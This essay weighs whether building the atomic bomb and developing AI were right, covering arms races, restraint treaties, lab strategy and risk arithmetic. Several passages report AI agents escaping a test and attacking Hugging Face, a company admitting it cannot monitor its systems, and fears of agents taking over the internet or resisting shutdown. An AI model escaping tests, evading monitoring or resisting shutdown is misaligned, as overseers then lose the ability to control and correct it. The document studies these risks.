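By 1945 the government had more freedom than any of its scientists. On 1 June an official committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, proposed in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that the United States instead demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. Under their proposal,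 the United States would then offer to give up the bomb if other countries accepted international control.

Franck and colleagues argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years and that an arms race would begin no later than "the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949. They also argued that leaders who thought international control was hopeless had even more reason to delay the demonstration, because rivals who were unsure that a bomb would work would be slower to start. Soviet spies had already weakened this last argument, though nobody in Chicago knew it.

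The argument that someone else would have done it anyway can't justify the bombing of Hiroshima, because no other country could have dropped an atomic bomb in 1945. A demonstration of the bomb might still have failed to end the war, and the US government may have been right to reject it.

The government might also have tried to prevent the arms race. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to bring the Soviet Union in as a partner before the bomb was finished. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the plan. Ord points out that in hindsight the plan had little downside, since the Soviets were getting the secrets anyway. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. One explanation Hatz reports is that Soviet leaders saw the offer as a way to make American dominance permanent. Nobody can know whether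 Stalin would have accepted an earlier, more generous offer.

### Can people hold back an invention?

Some people think such efforts are bound to fail eventually. In the classic version of this argument, *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that the branches of science are so entangled that suppressing one harmful technology would eventually mean stopping all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that military secrecy lasts perhaps five years, and that any official division of research into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten. Clancy quotes these passages and replies that even a few years' delay could be quite valuable now, if advanced AI is about to transform society.

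Nuclear technology fits von Neumann's description well. Reactors that generate electricity also make plutonium, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for fuel can enrich it further for bombs. But turning a technique into a weapon takes several more steps. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but to attack a city with it, somebody would have to produce the germs in bulk, turn them into a fine powder or spray, and test a way to spread them. A government can ban those steps and still allow microbiology.

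Bostrom proposes a broader claim, the *technological completion conjecture*. As EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it, people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow if scientific and technological development continues. This is weaker than *technological determinism*, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. The conjecture doesn't cover when an invention will arrive, what will come before it, or whether anyone will use it. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone will make an invention, the average wait is 50 years. A treaty that cuts the chance to 0.2% raises the average wait to 500 years. The conjecture holds in both cases, but the treaty gives people far longer to prepare.

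### Where restraint has held

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, tests both claims. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording partly supports von Neumann's point, because it restricts what the techniques may be used for rather than the techniques themselves. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, and no country now openly admits to having any.

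But the treaty has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it. After signing, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

The restraint on human cloning has lasted better. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys. Dozens of countries ban the cloning of babies, and no one has produced a confirmed case. Researchers do clone human embryos to obtain stem cells, so here too the ban covers one use of the technique rather than the technique itself. A closely related taboo failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had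 edited when they were embryos. A court later sent him to prison.

In both cases most countries gave up little by holding back. Germ weapons are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the side that uses them, and the United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on. As for cloning, few parents want a clone. Restraint is much harder, though still possible, when a technology could make a great deal of money or, like the bomb in 1942, win a war. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, although many others could have built them.

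These examples show that people don't always build whatever they can. None of them has lasted for centuries, so they don't show that a ban can last that long.

### Putting protection first

If people can change the order in which technologies arrive, they have more options than building a dangerous technology or refusing to build it. Bostrom prefers differential technological development to stopping all invention, and it can work only if people can change that order.

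Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 20 years and an effective defence in 30, and each year between them carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 10%. Getting the defence five years sooner halves the risk to about 5%, and so does delaying the weapon by five years. Bringing both forward by five years leaves the risk unchanged, because the gap is still ten years.

In practice, people have to know which technologies will be dangerous. In 1934 a government that wanted to slow work on atomic bombs could not have known which experiments to stop, since even Szilard was looking at the wrong elements. The dangerous version of a technology may also be easier to build. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, recommends differential development but points out that the hydrogen bomb arrived in the 1950s, while nobody had yet generated electricity from controlled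 fusion. Many inventions can be used both to protect and to harm, so money meant for protection may speed up the threat. And a country that holds back can't make its rivals do the same, just as Szilard could not stop Joliot-Curie from publishing.

Speeding up protection avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require everyone's agreement. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with electronic locks that open only with a code. It didn't need a rival's cooperation to do this, and an earlier start would have made the arsenal safer without weakening it. Sharing such devices with a rival can be harder. Hatz describes research that found that sharing complex safety technology requires close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side may reveal secrets about its own weapons.

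This affects how harshly we should judge people in the past. We can't fairly blame the physicists of 1934 for failing to slow a weapon that nobody could yet describe, but we can much more fairly blame governments that already had thousands of bombs for neglecting cheap ways to make them safer.

### Did humanity choose?

The review *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* says that building hydrogen bombs, a hundred or a thousand times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, is "what humanity chose to do". It then suggests that people will apparently build any weapon they can. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because if the hydrogen bomb was bound to come, nobody really chose it.

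A few people chose to develop the hydrogen bomb, and others objected. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised the American government not to rush to develop it, but President Truman overruled them three months later. Soviet leaders were pursuing their own version. Nearly everyone else, including most Americans and Russians, had no say.

The result depended on what both sides did, so even the leaders did not choose it in the ordinary sense. The table shows two ways a country might rank the possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

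| What the country wants | Neither side arms | Only it arms | Both arm | Only the rival arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly safety | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The upper hand | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Countries that want the upper hand do better by arming whatever the rival does, so both arm, though both would prefer that neither did. Countries that mainly want safety will hold back if they think the rival is more than 50% likely to do so. Franck and colleagues believed nations were in this more hopeful position, since they wrote that only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way of an agreement. If they were right, better diplomacy might have prevented the arms race. If each side instead wanted the upper hand, trust would not have been enough, and an agreement would have needed inspections or penalties to make cheating unattractive.

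It is therefore misleading to say that humanity chose the arms race. Humanity has no government that could have weighed the options, and saying it chose spreads the blame over billions of people who had no part in the decision. It may still be useful to ask what humanity would have chosen if it could have acted together, because the answer shows how much people lost by being unable to.

Individuals, states and institutions did make choices, and we can judge those choices. Whether a scientist chose rightly depends on what they knew, how much refusing could have changed, and whether they had a good reason to take part. By that standard, Frisch was right to speak in 1940, and Rotblat was right to leave in 1944. A state's choice is easier to judge in one respect, because a government can set a policy that no single employee could. The American government had good reason to start the project,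 but it could have considered Bohr's plan, and later a demonstration, more seriously.

An institution can be at fault even if most of its members act reasonably. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Once that threat had gone, the project's leaders apparently never held a formal review of whether to continue, and its secrecy rules kept scientists from raising the question together. A rule that tied further work to evidence about the original threat would have forced that discussion in late 1944, even if the leaders had then decided to continue because of the war with Japan.

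## Whether developing AI was right

AI came out of many separate decisions, unlike the atomic bomb, which the American government decided to build. Academics chose to study machines that learn, companies chose to pay for bigger ones, and a few founders set up laboratories to build machines as capable as people. Those laboratories continued after their leaders had warned that AI could cause human extinction. Each group knew different things and had different alternatives, so some of these decisions may have been right and others wrong.

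### Warnings about machines that did not exist

People were warning about thinking machines before artificial intelligence had a name. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that such machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". In a 1960 article in *Science*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt it, its makers need to be sure that the goal they gave it is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions.

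In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could start an "intelligence explosion". Good wanted people to build one, and he opened his paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on doing so early. Late in life, he suspected that the word "survival" should have been "extinction".

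These warnings came without dates, and nobody could test them. The people making the decisions were mostly academics and their funders, and many doubted that neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, would work at all. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simulated brain cells. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton recalls that most computer scientists thought the approach was nonsense, because they didn't believe a network that started with random connections could learn anything complicated.

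For 49 of his 50 years of work on AI, Hinton believed that brains were better than neural networks, according to The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that 20 or 30 years ago networks were so much worse than people at vision and language that it seemed silly to worry about them becoming smarter.

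Researchers could have worked on programs based on logic instead, or left the field. They could also have started working much earlier on how to control capable machines, and Wiener's article gave them good reason to. This would have taken little effort, so neglecting it is easier to criticise than the research itself.

### Companies take over

In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network in a contest for recognising objects in photographs and won easily. Google bought their company the next year. Progress now depended on expensive computers, so executives and investors had a lot of influence over how fast it went.

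Bostrom soon gave a fuller warning in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. The argument was still only theoretical, but it answered Samuel, since a machine would not need a will of its own to be dangerous. Companies could have responded by spending far more on safety or concentrating on specialised tools. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, later showed how useful such tools can be.

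DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build general AI, meaning machines that can do most of what people can. Others founded OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 with similar aims. These founders can't claim they were unaware of the risk. Ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

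OpenAI's founders could have acted on that belief without building the technology, by studying safety and advising governments. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the true mission is for general AI to go well, not for OpenAI to build it.

### The argument for a safety-minded laboratory

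Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research and was working on AI's risks by 2016. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes facing the "basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He concluded that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

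On this view, a careful company can make the whole industry safer. It can publish its safety methods and attract people who care about safety, and rivals then have to copy it to compete for staff. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them, and says those companies soon take more interest in that practice.

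Some events support the argument. *We must slow the pace* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that when Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Altman made the same promise that day. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised.

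Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the field. Suppose AI would carry a 10% risk of extinction without the careful company, and the company's example cuts this to 8%. Suppose its competition also brings powerful AI forward by two years, and each lost year of safety research would have cut the risk by a tenth. The risk is then 8% ÷ 0.9², or 9.9%, so the company has barely reduced it. If AI comes three years earlier instead, the risk is 11%, and the world would be safer without the company.

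Nobody has measured either effect. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses two lists of Anthropic's conduct, one by Amodei and one by a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei's includes delaying a powerful model, Mythos, and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Calvin's includes dropping a promise to slow down or stop, even alone, if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the research group METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

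Mowshowitz also argues that a company can set an example from second place, without pushing the most advanced models further. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully than setting one from the lead. This weakens the case for leading AI development more than the case for taking part in it.

Another worry is that every developer can justify its work by arguing that less careful people would otherwise take over. The journalist Ian Prasad Philbrick, quoted by The Week, calls this belief a "one-way ratchet" towards greater risk. OpenAI's founders worried about leaving general AI to Google, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to build safer models. Whatever good the two companies have done, the world ended up with three leading competitors instead of one.

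### Continuing after 2023

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that Amodei and Altman did not sign, and that some AI ethics researchers opposed the letter because it focused on hypothetical dangers instead of present misuse. In May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

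In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI rejected stopping AGI development forever as neither possible nor desirable, but promised to operate as if the risks were existential. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it suggested an international inspection agency and an agreed limit on how much AI could improve each year. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, OpenAI's leaders also argued that stopping would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail because AI was getting cheaper to build and more people were building it.

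That is a serious objection to a permanent worldwide ban, but a much weaker one to the yearly limit that OpenAI's leaders had proposed themselves. More than three years later, the leading laboratories were still discussing how to set such a limit.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a reasonable defence of not pausing the research, but governments could have used the time to design inspections and negotiate limits, which takes years and doesn't require a dangerous model.

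### The alarm of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. Cyprus Mail reported that on 3 September OpenAI announced a new model, Astra, and admitted that the company was increasingly unable to control or monitor its systems. Five days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

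In a post quoted in the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), Joe Benton, who had also left Anthropic, wrote that many colleagues who work on safety feel trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Rotblat faced much the same choice in 1944 but had to keep his reasons secret. Coxon and Benton could publish theirs, so their resignations had a much better chance of influencing others.

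On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

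Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, supported the call. Altman said that "pacing" did not mean stopping, and that no amount of competition justified recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. President Trump called the alarm a hoax, and Chinese state media described Amodei's plan as a Cold War tactic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each laboratory should set its own pace, since companies that cause harm face heavy legal liability. But that liability can't deter companies from causing extinction, because no one would survive to sue them.

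### What Hinton regrets

In November 2026 Hinton told the *Guardian* that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing" AI. Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it* reports that he doesn't consider himself a doomer and thinks AI could still lead to great things. He expects humanity to find out within a decade whether it can manage the risks, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

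This is a cautious remark about how things may turn out, and it doesn't imply that Hinton should have known better in the 1980s. When he left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

In November, Altman said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. He has not said that developing AI was a mistake. He could still defend the last four years, because a way of working that is acceptable for weak models may be reckless for stronger ones.

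### Proposals for limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. The limits would depend partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that keeping people in control is the reason both to continue building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

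On the same day, Amodei proposed a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block dangerous models and require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI instead relies on an agreement between companies and doesn't say who would check that they keep to it.

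Choosing a measure is also hard. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared models' scores for predicting text, where lower is better, with a general index of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 for prediction and 137 for ability, while its o3 scored 0.902 and 149. A limit of 0.89 on prediction would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, because o3 gained its ability in a later stage of training. Kaplan therefore prefers using several measures together with outside auditors.

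Critics doubt that such steps are enough. Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the old date or the new one. US Congress members Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

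### The case that it was right

AI has already done a lot of good. It helps people write, program and learn, and scientists use AlphaFold to study diseases. AI has also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero cites this as a sign of how far ahead the leading companies are.

One reply is that many of these benefits came from specialised tools and fairly weak models, neither of which comes close to threatening humanity. In 2023 OpenAI itself described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies. On this view, the good these systems do justifies building them, but not building something far more powerful. Defenders can answer that the next models will do even more good, and that people will die if that progress is delayed. Amodei's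 father, for example, died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

We can compare the lives lost by delaying AI with the risk of extinction. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6.2 million more deaths. That is the expected death toll from a 0.076% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. So if a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points, it would on average save more lives than it lost, even without counting future generations.

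Defenders also hope that AI will reduce other dangers, for instance by helping to stop cyberattacks or engineered diseases. The possible benefit depends on how large those dangers are. Ord's guesses for this century imply a risk of about 7% from everything except AI, compared with 10% from AI. On those figures, AI adds more risk this century than it could remove. The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 are 0.38% from AI and roughly 0.6% from everything else. By these estimates, AI would have to remove nearly two-thirds of the other risk to offset the risk it adds. The argument is much stronger if AI could bring lasting safety.

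### The case that it was wrong

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods. As International Business Times summarises their reasoning, AI will not stop improving at the human level, and once it can rewrite itself, the goals its makers try to instil will not be the ones that matter. Engineers also can't inspect its plans, because they grow neural networks through training instead of designing them part by part.

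Amodei replies that careful training and better ways of looking inside models can make the risk very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, says the company has no plan yet for making superintelligence do what people intend and is not clearly on track to find one. His admission weakens Amodei's case even for someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too certain. But Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is about present methods, so it supports waiting for better ones at least as much as never building superhuman AI.

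According to Mint (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that nuclear plants in Europe must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, while some AI companies put the risk of extinction at 10–20% and some of their engineers put it at 60–70%. He concluded that the AI industry is off by a factor of 10 to 50 million.

That factor is too high, because even certain extinction would be only 10 million times the limit. Russell also compared a total risk with a yearly one. Spread over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year, or roughly 100,000 times the limit. The corrected figure still supports his point, especially because a failed reactor would kill far fewer people than an AI that wiped out humanity.

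A defender could reply that engineers can calculate a reactor's risk from tests and experience, whereas the figures for AI are guesses. Society also accepts larger risks for larger benefits. Russell's comparison still raises a good question about who should bear the burden of proof. A company that wants to run a reactor has to show that it is safe. Hinton wants a similar rule for AI, modelled on drug approval, requiring companies to convince an independent authority that a model does more good than harm before they release it. The rule would also have to cover testing, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

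### One early choice and one recent one

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, a method for working out whether to strengthen or weaken each connection in a network to reduce the network's mistakes. They were right to publish by the evidence-relative standard, because their networks were tiny, most experts expected little from them, and the known warnings were about machines that nobody knew how to build.

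By the fact-relative standard, the answer depends on what would have happened without the paper. Others had found versions of the method before 1986, so the paper probably brought progress forward by a few years at most. Even that may have made little difference to when today's AI arrived, because it wasn't possible until computers were much faster. The paper could therefore have done little harm even if AI ends in catastrophe.

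Continuing to train stronger models after the spring of 2023, without any agreed limit, is harder to defend. The people in charge had just signed a warning about extinction, and OpenAI's leaders had described an alternative. They could fairly say that one company could not impose a limit on its rivals, and that the next model was unlikely to kill everyone. A single company could therefore justify continuing, provided that it did all it could to get limits for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic did ask for regulation, though critics question how consistently. Governments are much harder to excuse, because they could have set limits and didn't.

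Whether continuing to develop AI was right in the fact-relative sense depends on events that haven't happened yet. If Hinton is right about the next decade, people may learn part of the answer soon.

### How the verdict depends on the risk

Suppose all the leading companies could agree to a one-year delay, and that a year of safety research would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 0.1%, the delay saves about 820,000 lives on average, fewer than the 6.2 million lost to the delay. If the risk is 10%, it saves 82 million, and if the risk is 50%, it saves 410 million. The delay saves more lives than it loses once the risk is above about 0.8%. That threshold is much lower if future people are counted. If humanity could otherwise expect to last another 10,000 years, the delay would be worthwhile even at a risk of 0.1%.

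The table applies this test and some of the earlier break-even figures to different choices. The rows about building superhuman AI compare it with never building it.

| Choice | 0.1% risk | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the 1986 paper, on the evidence of the time | Right | Right | Right |
| Refusing a shared one-year delay, counting only people alive now | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
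| Building superhuman AI for greater wealth alone (Jones's 4.9%) | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Building it if it also halves the ordinary death rate (Jones's 29%) | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Building it for 1,400-year lives, counting only people alive now (Bostrom's 97%) | Right | Right | Right |
| Founding a careful company that brings AI forward by three years | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Building it under Russell's limit for nuclear plants | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

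Today's estimates of the risk don't change the verdict on the 1986 paper, which depends on what its authors knew at the time. Nor do they change the verdict on the careful company, which depends on whether the company raises or lowers the risk. In the earlier example, the company made extinction about 10% more likely than it would otherwise have been, whatever the starting risk. Someone who thinks the risk is only 0.1% should still want such a company to slow down, though much less is at stake than if the risk were 50%.

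A company that pauses alone achieves little, at any level of risk, if its rivals carry on at full speed and nobody uses the extra time to make their models safer. People who put the risk at 50% have far more reason than others to seek a shared limit, but their estimate is no evidence that one company can create that limit by stopping.
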